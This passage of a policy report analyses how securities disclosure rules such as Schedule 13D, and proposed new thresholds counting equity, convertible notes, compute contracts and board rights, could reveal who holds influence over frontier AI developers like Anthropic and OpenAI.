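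Suppose Tarn sells $100 billion of cloud services a year, of which Larch buys $8 billion. If Larch were the only customer Tarn had invested in, Tarn would report 8%.

Lee suggests a threshold that would be met when a customer accounts for more than a set percentage of the cloud business's revenue and the cloud company's investment in that customer cost more than a set amount. Lee leaves both numbers for the SEC to choose. The FCC's rule for broadcasters also combines a financial interest with a business tie.

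Unlike Schedule 13D, the proposal would apply even if the developer was private or its shares carried no votes, because the duty would fall on the cloud company. But the company might report only one combined figure. Amazon, for example, has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so readers might not be able to tell how much each developer was spending. The report also wouldn't disclose votes, board rights or the terms of a compute contract.

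Lee also wants companies to separately report gains on their stakes in businesses they trade with. Amazon's pre-tax gain on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, more than the increase in its operating income. The case for this change is weaker, because these gains already appear as separate items in the accounts and, as Lee acknowledges, analysts reacted to them within hours.

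### Making large private developers report

Dorna Moini, in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, proposes that developers above a certain size should have to publish the same reports as public companies. Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act already requires this of some unlisted companies, depending mainly on how many shareholders they have. Since 2012 the threshold has been 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who do not meet the SEC's standards for wealthy or expert investors. Most employees who receive shares as pay do not count. A company can therefore be worth hundreds of billions of dollars and stay below the threshold.

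Moini would add triggers based on measures such as a company's value or revenue. A company that passed them would have to publish audited accounts and its important contracts but would not have to list its shares.

Registration under section 12(g) would also be the simplest way to apply the existing Schedule 13D rule to a private developer. If OpenAI registered a class of voting shares, its investors would be subject to section 13(d) as they would be after a listing, with the same gaps for early investors and non-voting shares.

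One objection to requiring disclosure is that large private companies such as Cargill and Koch publish little and cause no obvious trouble. Moini accepts this for most industries but argues that frontier AI developers resemble infrastructure because so many businesses now depend on their models. That is a reason to know whether a developer is financially sound, but Moini says securities law is the wrong tool for AI safety.

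In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose a different change to the same law. Companies would have to register after raising a fixed amount privately, for example $1 billion over their lifetime, or after reaching 250 shareholders. Each person behind a pooled investment vehicle would count toward that number, instead of the whole vehicle counting as one shareholder. OpenAI would exceed the $1 billion threshold, since it raised more than $100 billion in a single round.

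They also propose requiring a company to report a serious AI failure within four business days if it affected the business, and to describe its dependence on outside suppliers every year. That annual section would cover reliance on a single cloud provider, which is close to what a regulator would want to know about compute.

Their evidence suggests that companies rarely volunteer bad news. They collected 7,856 AI-related announcements that companies filed with the SEC between November 2022 and September 2025. Most were about business deals, and few concerned safety. About two-thirds of the announcements they could classify were positive, though the exact share is uncertain because an AI model did the sorting.

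The weakness of this approach for AI oversight is that companies would report only what is "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor. Amazon could decide not to report its right to consult with a developer's managers because the right didn't affect Amazon's share price, even though a safety regulator would want to know about it.

The table applies the New York law and the three SEC proposals to known cases.

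| Law or proposal | Microsoft's stake in OpenAI | Amazon's stake in Anthropic | SpaceX's compute contract with Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAISE Act, section 1428 | Microsoft's name, without a percentage | Not shown | Not shown |
| Lee | Only the share of Microsoft's cloud revenue from companies it has invested in | Only the same figure for Amazon | Not shown, because SpaceX has no known stake |
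| Moini | Shown if the shares carry votes | No change, because Anthropic already reports to the SEC | No change, for the same reason |
| Strauss and colleagues | Shown if the shares carry votes | No change | Probably described as a dependency |

### The SEC's current direction

The SEC is unlikely to adopt any of these proposals soon. Strauss and colleagues note that its chair, Paul Atkins, wants companies to disclose only what matters to a reasonable investor. President Trump has proposed that companies report twice a year instead of every quarter. The agency has also withdrawn a proposal on conflicts of interest in financial firms' use of AI.

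The SEC staff's 2026 guidance on Schedule 13D has mostly eased the rules for large shareholders, and none of it affects holders of non-voting shares.

Strauss and colleagues, like Lee, try to fit their requests to this approach by arguing that the missing information matters to investors. It would be harder to persuade the SEC to collect information mainly for AI safety regulators. New York's office already has a safety mandate and the power to request more information, so it could probably add questions about large investors sooner than the SEC.

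## Has Schedule 13D reporting worked where it applies?

Schedule 13D filings often give investors new information. When an activist investor, who buys shares to press for changes at a company, reveals a stake, the share price typically rises 5% to 8% more than the market. But nearly a third of first filings in 2022 were late, investors can build large financial interests without filing, and fines are far smaller than what a late filer can gain. Almost all of this evidence concerns publicly traded shares, so it is a weak guide to whether similar reports would help a regulator that oversees AI developers.

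### How share prices react to a filing

Researchers test whether filings contain news by comparing the company's stock return around the filing date with the market's. If the shares rise 7% while the market rises 2%, the excess return is 5%.

The SEC reviewed many such studies for its 2023 rule. The table shows four, by Lucian Bebchuk, Alon Brav, Edward Swanson and Ulf von Lilienfeld-Toal, each with co-authors.

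| Study | Whose filings | Years | Average excess return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bebchuk | Activist hedge funds | 1994–2007 | About 6% |
| Brav | Activist hedge funds | 1994–2018 | About 5% |
| Swanson | Hedge funds and other private activists | 1994–2014 | 5% |
| Von Lilienfeld-Toal | Outside shareholders of all types | 2001–2016 | 7% to 8% |

In the first three studies, the gains on average did not reverse over the next three to five years. They were much larger at small companies. Brav and his co-authors found a rise of about 9% for the smallest third and only 2% to 3% for the rest. Frontier AI developers are among the most valuable companies in the world, so a filing about one of them might move its price less.

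These gains overstate the value of the reporting rule. Investors bid up the shares mainly because they expect the activist to improve the company or get it sold, and they would eventually have learned about the campaign without the form. Some of the gain may come from activists' skill at picking shares that would have recovered anyway, although one study the SEC reviewed estimated that part at only 13%.

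SEC staff sorted 15,724 first Schedule 13D filings from 2011 to 2021 and classed only a fifth as likely activist campaigns. The rest mostly followed mergers, stock market listings, private share sales or pay awards. In this larger group, the share price moved around the day the investor passed 5% and barely changed when the investor filed the form. In the few cases staff checked, the company had already announced the deal. Cloud companies' stakes in AI developers also come from negotiated deals, so they resemble this group more than they resemble activists' stakes.

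### What investors do before they file

Until 2024, an investor had ten days to file after passing 5% and could keep buying in the meantime. *Pre-Disclosure Accumulations by Activist Investors* (Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues, 2013) examined about 2,000 filings by activist hedge funds between 1994 and 2007. More than 40% of the funds used a large part of the ten days. But the median stake at filing was only 6.3%, and unusual trading volume suggested that the funds did most of their extra buying on the day they passed 5% and the day after.

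The SEC found a similar pattern in the trades that investors listed in 2,370 Schedule 13D filings from 2011 to 2021. About 80% of investors had bought their whole reported stake within five business days of passing 5%, and 97% had bought at least nine-tenths of it.

Other investors also buy during this period, and some seem to know that a filing is coming. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shining a Light on Strategically Leaked Plans of Activist Investors* (2020) describes a study that identified institutions with advance information about activists' filings. Activists have a reason to leak their plans, because friendly shareholders who buy early can later vote with them. Managers of the target company may also notice the buying. Zeng, in *Do Managers Exploit Private Information about Their Firm's Investor Base?*, found that insiders at the target bought more shares than usual, and sold fewer, in the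 days before a filing.

### Does faster disclosure help investors?

In March 2011 the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz petitioned the SEC to cut the filing deadline from ten days to one. It argued that new trading methods let investors build much larger stakes in secret than Congress had expected in 1968. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Robert Jackson objected that the firm had offered only a few examples, and that faster disclosure could hurt the shareholders it was meant to protect.

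Their objection depends on how activists make money. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and a fund's campaign would raise its value by 6%, or $60 million. If the fund can buy 6% of the shares before the price moves, it gains $3.6 million. If it has to file sooner and can buy only 5%, it gains $3 million. If the campaign costs $3.3 million, the fund goes ahead in the first case but not in the second, and the other shareholders miss out on more than $56 million. They may also lose because managers work harder when they fear an activist, and earlier filing would reduce that fear.

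Early disclosure also gives managers time to adopt a poison pill, which lets other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if any investor's stake passes a set threshold. A significant proportion of these pills had thresholds of 15% or less. Bebchuk and colleagues wanted any shorter disclosure deadline to apply only to companies that had ruled out such low thresholds.

Partners at Wachtell replied that the SEC did not need a study before acting, and warned of "endless and ultimately inconclusive academic debate". Their main concern was fairness to people who sell during the ten days. A federal judge said in February 2026 that Congress had the same concern, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

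Bebchuk and his colleagues had the better evidence. They found no growth in activists' stakes over their 14 years of data, which ended in 2007. The SEC's figures suggest that little changed afterward. In 2022, the median stake in prominent activists' first filings was 6.6%. New technology was therefore a poor reason to change the ten-day period, though this evidence doesn't settle whether ten days was the right length.

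### The SEC's estimates of costs and benefits

When the SEC cut the filing deadline to five business days in 2023, it tried to measure what each side stood to gain or lose. It sorted past campaigns by whether the activist would have finished buying shares by the new deadline.

| Yearly averages, 2011–2021 | Finished buying by the new deadline | Still buying after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of campaigns | 173 | 42 |
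| Excess return around the filing | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| Increase in the company's value per campaign | $36 million | $151 million |
| Sellers' possible losses to better-informed traders, all campaigns | $23 million | $26 million |

The last row adds up to $49 million a year. It covers losses on shares sold to buyers other than the activist between the new deadline and the actual filing, and assumes that all unusual trading came from people with advance knowledge. Some of these traders may have reacted to the same public news as the activist. The money also moves from one investor to another, so preventing these losses would not make investors as a group richer.

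The 42 campaigns in the right-hand column raised the value of their target companies by about $6.3 billion a year in total. Critics treated this as the possible cost of the rule, but shareholders would lose that much only if activists abandoned all 42 campaigns. The SEC expected nearly all of the activists to adapt by buying faster, accepting a smaller stake or using derivatives such as swaps.

Comparing the two figures still shows why the dispute was hard to settle. If the shorter deadline prevented just one average campaign in the right-hand column every three years, shareholders would lose about as much as the rule could save sellers.

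The SEC did not offer either figure as an estimate of the rule's costs or benefits. It justified the change mainly by benefits it could not put in dollars, such as greater trust in the market and prices that would be up to date as much as three days sooner in about 120 campaigns a year. It expected compliance costs to be relatively minor, though heavier for small or inexperienced filers. All these figures predate the change, so they are forecasts of its effects. The change probably did little good or harm, since most activists had been finishing their buying within five business days anyway.

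### How a hedge fund used swaps at CSX

The best-known dispute over avoiding Schedule 13D concerned the American railroad CSX. The Children's Investment Fund (TCI), a London hedge fund, wanted changes at CSX and by 2007 had bought cash-settled swaps covering more than 14% of the railroad's shares. The swaps gave TCI the gains on those shares but not the votes.

TCI spread the swaps among eight banks, which generally bought CSX shares to cover what they might owe TCI. Spreading the swaps kept each bank's holding below 5%, so none of the banks had to report either. TCI also bought some shares outright and worked with another fund, 3G. The two funds filed a joint Schedule 13D only in December 2007, then proposed their own candidates for CSX's board.

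CSX sued in 2008, and the trial judge in *CSX v. Children's Investment Fund* held that TCI had used the swaps as part of a plan to evade reporting, and treated it as the owner of the banks' shares. He also found that TCI and 3G had acted as a group for months before they filed. But he concluded that earlier rulings barred him from canceling their votes, and their candidates won four of the board's twelve seats.

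In 2011 the judges of an appeals court could not agree on whether swaps made TCI, a hedge fund, a beneficial owner of CSX shares. They left that question undecided and sent the case back for more findings on whether TCI and another fund had formed a group. Under the SEC staff's July 2026 guidance, investors can still use swaps in most cases to build a position without reporting it.

The case shows that detecting a violation early matters more than ruling on it later. When the trial judge ruled that the funds had filed late, they were already close to winning the seats they wanted.

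### Forms that reveal little about an investor's plans

Investors must state their plans on Schedule 13D, but many give a very general answer. SEC staff who read filings from 2011 to 2021 found that many investors reported holding shares for investment and stated no plans. An outsider who doubts such a statement would need the investor's emails or meeting notes to disprove it.

Elon Musk's first report on his Twitter shares shows that a filing can reveal little about an investor's plans. He filed it on April 4, 2022, using the short form for passive investors. According to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2026), he had told Twitter board members on March 31 that he was considering buying the company, and had accepted a board seat on April 3. He filed the long form on April 5. The SEC charged him only with reporting late, not with misstating his purpose.

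### Late filings and the 2024 enforcement sweep

About 29% of first Schedule 13D filings in 2022, or roughly 340, were late, after allowing for weekends and holidays. Between 2011 and 2021, likely activists filed late about 11% of the time, compared with 34% for investors who had mostly acquired their shares through deals or pay awards. Bebchuk and his colleagues had found that about 10% of activist funds' filings were late in earlier years, and suggested that the SEC enforce the existing deadline better before shortening it.

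In September 2024 the SEC settled with 23 investors over late reports of large holdings and insiders' trades. Davis Polk's *SEC announces enforcement sweep targeting late beneficial ownership and insider transaction reports* adds that two public companies settled for contributing to their insiders' filing failures and not disclosing them. The SEC found the cases by using software to analyze filings. The fines ranged from $10,000 to $750,000 and totaled just over $3.8 million, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Enforcement Sweep Picks up Multiple Companies and Insiders with Late Filings*.

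The largest fine, $750,000, went to Google's parent, Alphabet, according to InvestmentNews' *Goldman Sachs, Alphabet among firms hit with $3.8B SEC late filing penalties* (2024), whose headline should say million instead of billion. Alphabet had also been late with a separate report that large investment managers must file. The fine equaled about a minute of Alphabet's 2024 revenue, which was about $350 billion. Even a company with large legal and accounting departments can miss these deadlines, and fines of this size give it little financial reason to meet them.

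### The SEC's case against Elon Musk

Musk's trust passed 5% of Twitter on March 14, 2022, and had to report by March 24. It filed 11 days late and by then owned more than 9%. Between the deadline and the filing, it spent more than $500 million on Twitter shares. On the day of the report, the share price rose 27%, from $39.31 to $49.97.

Someone who sold 1,000 shares at the trust's average price on April 1 received about $39,300. One trading day later, those shares were worth almost $50,000 at the close. At that price, the trust's purchases after the deadline would have cost about $145 million more, close to the $150 million that the SEC said Musk had saved. A late report can therefore save a buyer a lot of money, though such a large jump is unusual and some of it probably reflected Musk's fame.

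The SEC sued Musk in January 2025 (*SEC v. Musk*). He argued, among other things, that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing him to speak. A federal court rejected that argument in February 2026, according to Ervine (2026). It also found that the reporting rule was not unconstitutionally vague, and let the case continue.

In May the SEC agreed to settle. The trust would pay $1.5 million without admitting or denying the allegations, and the SEC would drop its claims against Musk personally (SEC, *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003*, 2026). The agency also gave up its demand for the $150 million. In December 2024 its lawyers had asked for more than $200 million to settle (White, *U.S. Judge Allows SEC-Musk Deal Despite ‘Significant Misgivings’*, 2026).

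Judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved the settlement on July 8, 2026, but said the SEC's decisions in the case raised "red flags". Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s judge has ‘significant misgivings’ about $1.5 million Twitter settlement*, reports that the SEC admitted it had never before settled such a case with a trust without also settling with the person who ran or benefited from it. The judge said she could reject the deal only if it was so unreasonable that it would make a mockery of the court.

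Bloomberg Government's *SEC Defends Settlement With Musk After Judge Cites ‘Red Flags’* (2026) reports that the SEC's lawyers defended the $1.5 million penalty by citing the risk and expense of appeals. The penalty is the largest the agency has won for a violation of section 13(d) alone, but The Next Web's *Judge approves Musk’s $1.5m SEC Twitter settlement despite ‘red flags’* (2026) calculates that it is only about one cent for each dollar the SEC said investors had lost. A penalty that small would not deter an investor who cared only about money.

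Shareholders can try to recover more by suing. In September 2023 a judge in New York let Twitter investors pursue a fraud claim against Musk over the same late report, according to Kramer Levin's *New York District Court Holds Late 13D Filing Can Lead to Private Damages Under Section 10(b)*. Their case is harder to prove than the SEC's, because fraud requires proof that he meant to deceive investors or was reckless, while section 13(d) applies even to honest mistakes.

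### What carries over to AI developers

Bebchuk and Jackson's main objection to faster disclosure is that an activist needs time to buy shares before the price rises, from sellers who don't know who is buying. This mostly does not apply to cloud companies. Amazon and Google negotiated their investments with Anthropic, which knew who they were and agreed to the price. Prompt reporting would not make such a stake more expensive, although publishing its terms could help competitors.

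Schedule 13D mainly benefits shareholders who might otherwise sell too cheaply. That benefit would also be smaller for a private developer, because few people can sell shares in one. Employees sometimes can, and they might ask for a higher price if they knew a large investor was increasing its stake. But an AI reporting rule would need a different justification, such as helping a regulator see who can influence safety decisions or competition. The different justification could matter in court, because the ruling against Musk's First Amendment claim rested on the balance Congress had struck to protect investors.

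The studies of share prices cannot test that justification. A price might rise 10% on news that an investor wants to sell the company, even though a sale may have no effect on safety. It might not move at all on news that the investor can see unreleased models or withdraw compute at short notice. To learn whether such reports were useful, researchers would have to look at what regulators did with them, such as whether they opened an inquiry they would not otherwise have opened.

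A public company's shareholders, rivals and managers read Schedule 13D filings closely because they have money at stake. CSX sued TCI itself, and Twitter's investors sued Musk more than two years before the SEC did. A private developer already knows about its investors' stakes and has little reason to complain if one of them reports late. If the reports were confidential, journalists and competitors could not check them either.

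The regulator would therefore have to do most of the checking. It could require both the investor and the developer to report and then compare the two reports. Relying on one side would be risky, because Anthropic and its partners often don't name each other in their public filings.

Penalties would also need a different basis. The SEC could estimate the harm from Musk's delay because Twitter's share price jumped when he reported his stake. A private developer has no public share price, so a court could not easily match the fine for a late report to the damage.

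Avoidance is the Schedule 13D problem most likely to carry over unchanged to a rule for AI developers. If the new rule counted non-voting shares but not loans or compute contracts, investors could avoid reporting by using loans or contracts, as TCI did with swaps. Investors would also probably give vague answers about their plans, though their answers about contracts and payments would be easier to check.

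Late filing might be common among cloud companies too, since they acquire their shares through deals, and investors who did so were three times as likely as activists to file late. But the SEC receives more than a thousand first Schedule 13D filings a year, while only a few dozen companies have large stakes in frontier developers or large contracts with them. A small office could keep a list of those companies and call any that missed a deadline.

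## What would a reporting threshold for AI developers have to count?

A rule that counted only voting shares would miss every large supplier that owns part of Anthropic. Counting all shares would cover Amazon and Google but miss SpaceX, which from early 2027 can withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing capacity on 90 days' notice. To cover all three, a rule would also have to count compute contracts. Congress could impose such a rule on every frontier developer, but the SEC could impose it only on developers that are public or have to register. From January 2027, New York will be able to ask for much of this information.

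### Which developers to cover

Laws in New York and California cover developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The best reason to reuse that threshold is that developers already have to check whether they have passed it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers by reasoning for longer, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many larger models at coding and math. Training o1-mini almost certainly took less compute than the legal threshold. Compute is also hard to count. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, lawmakers have to decide whether the lost work counts. States could decide differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not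 another.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead choose which companies to cover by how much they spend. Their example is $1 billion a year on AI research and development, though they say lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on compute. A spending test suits an ownership rule because investors own part of a company, not part of a model. But training keeps getting cheaper, so a company could eventually build a frontier model while spending less than the threshold. A company with other businesses would also have to separate its AI research spending from the rest.

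A rule could cover any developer that passes either test. The list would still be short. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten US companies at the frontier. The regulator would need to publish the list, because an investor can't easily tell from outside how much a private company spends.

### Which shares to count

A threshold could count only votes, because they let an investor replace the board and companies already know how to count them. One reason to count all shares instead is that, as the Fed points out, managers may listen to a large investor even if it has no votes. A votes-only rule is also easy to avoid, because a developer can choose to issue non-voting shares.

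Counting convertible notes as shares stops investors from using notes to stay below the threshold. But it can overstate a stake, because a developer may repay some notes in cash, as Anthropic will if Amazon's notes mature without converting.

An investor's percentage also depends on which shares are included in the total. Cape Fear Advisors' widest count of Anthropic's shares is 37% higher than the count of shares in issue, so an investor with 900 million shares would own 6.8% on the narrow count and just under 5% on the wide one. The rule would have to specify in advance which total to use. The form could then ask for the number of shares held and the terms of any notes, so that the regulator could calculate the other percentages.

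A dollar threshold would catch investments that are large in dollars but small as a share of the company. Five percent of Anthropic was worth about $55 billion at its listing price, and Nvidia's $10 billion purchase came to only 0.91%. But a fixed dollar amount would catch more ordinary funds as developers become more valuable.

Dollar thresholds can also exclude investments that fall short by a trivial amount. In the private sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft each agreed to invest $1 billion. Each received 12,048,192 shares at $83, for a total of $999,999,936. A rule that began at exactly $1 billion would have missed all three investments because each was $64 short.

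Those companies had no reporting threshold to avoid, but others might deliberately stay below one. Adding up purchases over several years and counting affiliates together would make that harder. An investor that stayed below 5% of Anthropic to avoid reporting would also give up the chance to own more of a company it wanted to invest in. It would give up less by replacing shares with loans or supply contracts, which is a reason to count those too.

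### How to measure a compute contract

The simplest measure is the total that a developer has agreed to pay each supplier. A regulator could instead count only the payments that neither side can cancel early, or the average payment per year. The table compares these measures for Anthropic's five largest known suppliers. It leaves out smaller suppliers, so each supplier's share of the total is slightly too high.

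| Supplier | Share of total contract value | Share of payments neither side can cancel early | Share of average yearly payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 23% | 29% | 17% |
| Amazon | 21% | 26% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 9% | 11% | 7% |
| Broadcom | 24% | 30% | 26% |
| SpaceX | 23% | 5% | 38% |

These columns are based on totals of about $524 billion, $424 billion and $97 billion. The middle column assumes that Anthropic owes SpaceX about $20 billion before either side can end their contract. The last column assumes that payments are spread evenly over each contract and that SpaceX's full monthly charge applies.

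At a 10% threshold, Microsoft would have to report only if the rule counted payments that neither side can cancel. SpaceX would have to report under either of the other two measures, but not under that one.

Total contract value is easy to check because both sides have signed the contract, but it makes long contracts look more important than short ones. Yearly payments better show which suppliers the developer depends on now. However, a large discount lowers those payments and makes the supplier look less important, even though the discount may make the developer more dependent on that supplier.

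A regulator would struggle to measure the computing itself, because an hour on one kind of chip is not equal to an hour on another, and developers prefer to keep their total capacity secret. Anthropic, for example, uses four kinds of chip, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and manages them "as a single, fungible pool", according to the prospectus quoted in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

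None of these measures shows how fast a supplier could leave, so the form would also need to ask for the notice period.

A threshold based on the contract's share of the supplier's revenue would miss some of the most important suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Akamai equals 39% of Akamai's yearly revenue, but Akamai receives less than 2% of Anthropic's compute payments. Google's much larger contract equals only about 4% of Alphabet's revenue, and Amazon's equals 1.5% of Amazon's revenue. A 10% threshold would therefore miss Google and Amazon but catch Akamai, Broadcom (39%) and SpaceX (63%). It would also catch Microsoft's sales to OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that these sales brought in $10 billion in the quarter to September 30, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

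The rule would also have to define who counts as a supplier. Cape Fear Advisors describes a company that bought chips from Google and leases them to Anthropic. The leasing company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, and the details are scattered across four other companies' filings. Google, Broadcom and the leasing company could each claim that another was the supplier. About $206 billion of Anthropic's capacity deals use Nvidia chips, but Anthropic rents them from other companies.

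Companies could stay below the threshold by splitting one contract among several owners. A rule could require the developer to name everyone who makes, owns, operates or guarantees the computing capacity behind a large contract. That would include some companies with little influence over the developer, such as data-center landlords, so the requirement would work better as a question on the form than as a separate reason to file.

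### Rights that matter at any size

Some rights give their holder influence however small its stake is, as the CFIUS rules on foreign investors already recognize. A list for AI developers could include:

- a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to appoint someone to either
- a veto over a sale of the developer, its funding or the release of a model
- exclusivity, or a promise to launch new models on a partner's cloud first
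- a copy of the developer's models, or a license to continue its work
- the power to withhold promised money if the developer misses a target

Events at OpenAI in November 2023 support such a list, because Microsoft's license and computing capacity mattered more than the size of its stake. But some of the listed rights are routine. Venture capital funds usually get vetoes, and lenders often restrict what borrowers can do. If every holder of such a right had to file, a regulator could receive dozens of reports about ordinary financial terms.

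Limiting the list to holders that also supply the developer, sell its products or compete with it would remove most of these. It is harder to decide whether to count rights to see financial information. CFIUS does not count them, but cloud companies in the FTC study actually used theirs. Filers could be asked to disclose these rights on the form, but holding them would not be a reason to file.

### Four rules tested on seven relationships

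The table shows how four possible rules would apply to seven known relationships, assuming that each rule covers private developers as well as public ones and that a supplier must report once it receives 10% of a developer's yearly compute payments.

| Relationship | 5% of a voting class | 5% of all equity, as converted | 5% of all equity or 10% of compute payments | Any listed board, consent or exclusivity right |
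| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Missed | Caught | Caught | Unknown |
| Google and Anthropic | Missed | Caught | Caught | Unknown |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Missed | Missed | Missed | Unknown |
| Broadcom and Anthropic | Missed | Missed | Caught | Unknown |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | Missed | Missed | Caught | Unknown |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Unknown | Caught | Caught | Caught until at least July 2024, unknown now |
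| Nvidia and OpenAI | Unknown | Missed | Unknown | Unknown |

The voting rule gives unclear results for OpenAI because public sources don't explain what votes its investors' shares carry. Private companies often issue a new series of shares each time they raise money. Nvidia owns about 4% of OpenAI, but it provided more than a quarter of the $110 billion that OpenAI announced in February. If the shares from that round form a separate voting class, Nvidia could hold far more than 5% of that class. A fund that bought a tenth of a much smaller round could also exceed 5% of its class, which would be a false alarm.

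At Anthropic, the voting rule would at most produce reports from the founders and some investment funds, which would reveal nothing about its suppliers.

Counting all equity works well for the three largest stakes held by cloud companies. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI would easily exceed the threshold, although its exact size is uncertain. New investment in February should have reduced it to about 23%, but Microsoft still reported about 27% on an as-converted basis for the quarter to March 31, according to bubbles.town. Counting all equity would also require at least one pointless report, on Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds 6.4% of the shares in issue but belongs to Anthropic itself.

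Broadcom would still own less than 5% of Anthropic's equity even if it took all the Anthropic notes it has agreed to accept and could convert them into shares at the listing price. At the end of September, Amazon held all of Anthropic's outstanding notes and Broadcom held none.

If the threshold also counted compute payments, it would cover SpaceX and Broadcom. SpaceX is the clearest case for counting them, because it has no known stake and a rule based only on stakes would miss it. Broadcom may not need to be covered, since it probably can't take its chips back while Anthropic pays the rent. Whether the rule covers Nvidia's relationship with OpenAI depends on whether a chip designer counts as a supplier when the developer rents the chips from another company.

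The rights rule is the hardest to test because companies black out contract terms or never publish them. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and in 2025 it reportedly had to approve OpenAI's restructuring. In 2024, Amazon had a right to be told first if someone might take control of Anthropic, but whether that right survived the listing is unclear. One argument for the rule is that it would make companies disclose information the public doesn't have, but without that information it is impossible to predict how many useful reports the rule would produce.

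### Why intent is a poor test here

Schedule 13D separates active investors from passive ones mainly by their intent. This works reasonably well for a fund whose only connection to a company is its shares, but badly for Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Rijo's table lists how each of them invests in Anthropic, supplies it with compute, sells Claude to its own customers and offers competing models.

Suppose a cloud company, Tarn, owns 6% of the voting shares of an AI developer, Larch, and supplies much of its compute. Tarn offers Larch a discount if Larch trains its next model on Tarn's new chips. Tarn wants to sell chips, and could truthfully say that it holds the shares only for profit. But if Larch agrees, Tarn will have changed how Larch builds its models. A regulator could spend months deciding whether Tarn made the offer as a supplier or as a shareholder, but the effect on Larch would be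 the same either way.

The choice of form could instead depend on the investor's commercial relationship with the developer. An investor above 5% would file the long form if it supplied a set share of the developer's compute, sold the developer's models or offered competing ones. Both sides can check these facts. Tarn would file the long form, while a pension fund with the same 6% stake and no business with Larch would file the short one.

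The best argument for keeping intent as a filing test is that an investor's current contracts do not reveal its plans, such as buying the whole company. The long form could still include a question about plans, as Schedule 13D does, as long as the answer did not determine who had to file it.

### Who should file?

A developer knows all its large investors and suppliers, and a regulator can easily find a handful of developers. New York makes developers responsible for reporting their ownership, as the federal government does with defense contractors that have foreign ties. But an investor knows things the developer may not, such as whether the investor has agreed to sell its shares or has used derivatives to offset its financial interest.

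Cape Fear Advisors' comparison of 18 relationships between Anthropic and other companies shows how much each side leaves out when it can decide what to disclose. Anthropic's prospectus named the other company in 12, and the other companies' filings named Anthropic in eight. Together, the documents covered 16 of the 18.

Companies in that comparison mostly named Anthropic when it was a large customer. Akamai did so because the contract was "no longer immaterial" to its business. Alphabet and Microsoft, which get a much smaller share of their revenue from Anthropic, did not name it in their 2026 filings. If a new rule covered only contracts that were material to the supplier's business, the largest cloud companies could leave theirs unreported. A fixed threshold based on the developer's payments would avoid this.

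Requiring both sides to file everything would be thorough but repetitive. It would take less paperwork for the developer to file a full list and for each company on it to confirm or correct its own entry. The regulator could easily identify any company that refused, and would not have to rely on one side's honesty.

### Trade secrets and public filings

Public filings let journalists, researchers and rivals find mistakes that a small agency would miss. The main objection is that they could reveal what developers pay for compute. A rival could use that information in its own negotiations or to estimate how much capacity a developer will have next year.

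Publishing prices can also hurt buyers. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete producers charged, hoping to increase competition. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found that average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, probably because the producers could see and match each other's prices. Only a few companies can supply compute on the scale a frontier developer needs, so publishing what they charge could raise the price of chips too.

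In its listing, Anthropic published its suppliers' names, its minimum payments and the length of its contracts, but blacked out chip prices and funding targets. A reporting rule could follow this division, making the same kind of information public and sending the rest to the regulator in confidence.

The November share sale is evidence that publicity need not deter investment in large developers. Seven suppliers paid about $26 billion for Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic (2026) named all of them when it announced the deal. A small developer that needs one cloud partner has less bargaining power, and might lose a deal if the partner wanted secrecy. A high spending threshold would keep such developers outside the rule.

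### How soon, and how often?

Schedule 13D filers must report within five business days because other investors are trading in the meantime. An AI regulator does not trade, so it could allow 30 days to report a new stake without much loss.

It would need regular updates, though, because these deals change quickly. SpaceX's prospectus described a contract worth $1.25 billion a month, but by October Anthropic expected to be paying $3.1 billion a month under more than one agreement. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between its first public filing on October 26 and the final prospectus on November 19. The suppliers that bought shares in November also did not sign an agreement to hold them for a set period, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

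Quarterly updates would match how often Amazon's notes can convert. Board rights, vetoes and exclusivity terms should be reported sooner, perhaps within five business days, because a regulator may need them during a crisis. OpenAI's board fired and reinstated Sam Altman within five days, so a regulator could have used Microsoft's license terms only if it already had them.

Once developers are publicly listed, they could fairly complain that the reporting duty duplicates their SEC filings. They could meet part of the duty by pointing to those filings, but the filings would not cover everything. In their latest quarterly reports, Broadcom refers to Anthropic as "our customer" and SpaceX calls it "Customer B", so a reader who did not already know about these contracts would not learn from the reports that they are with Anthropic.

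### Who could impose the rule?

The SEC could most easily change what public companies publish. Lee, whose petition asks for separate reporting of cloud revenue, lists provisions of the main securities laws that let the agency decide what company reports must contain. The SEC could, for example, extend the yearly list of large owners to non-voting classes. Anthropic would then have to name Amazon and Google, which own about 50% and 45% of the Class N shares that the prospectus accounts for.

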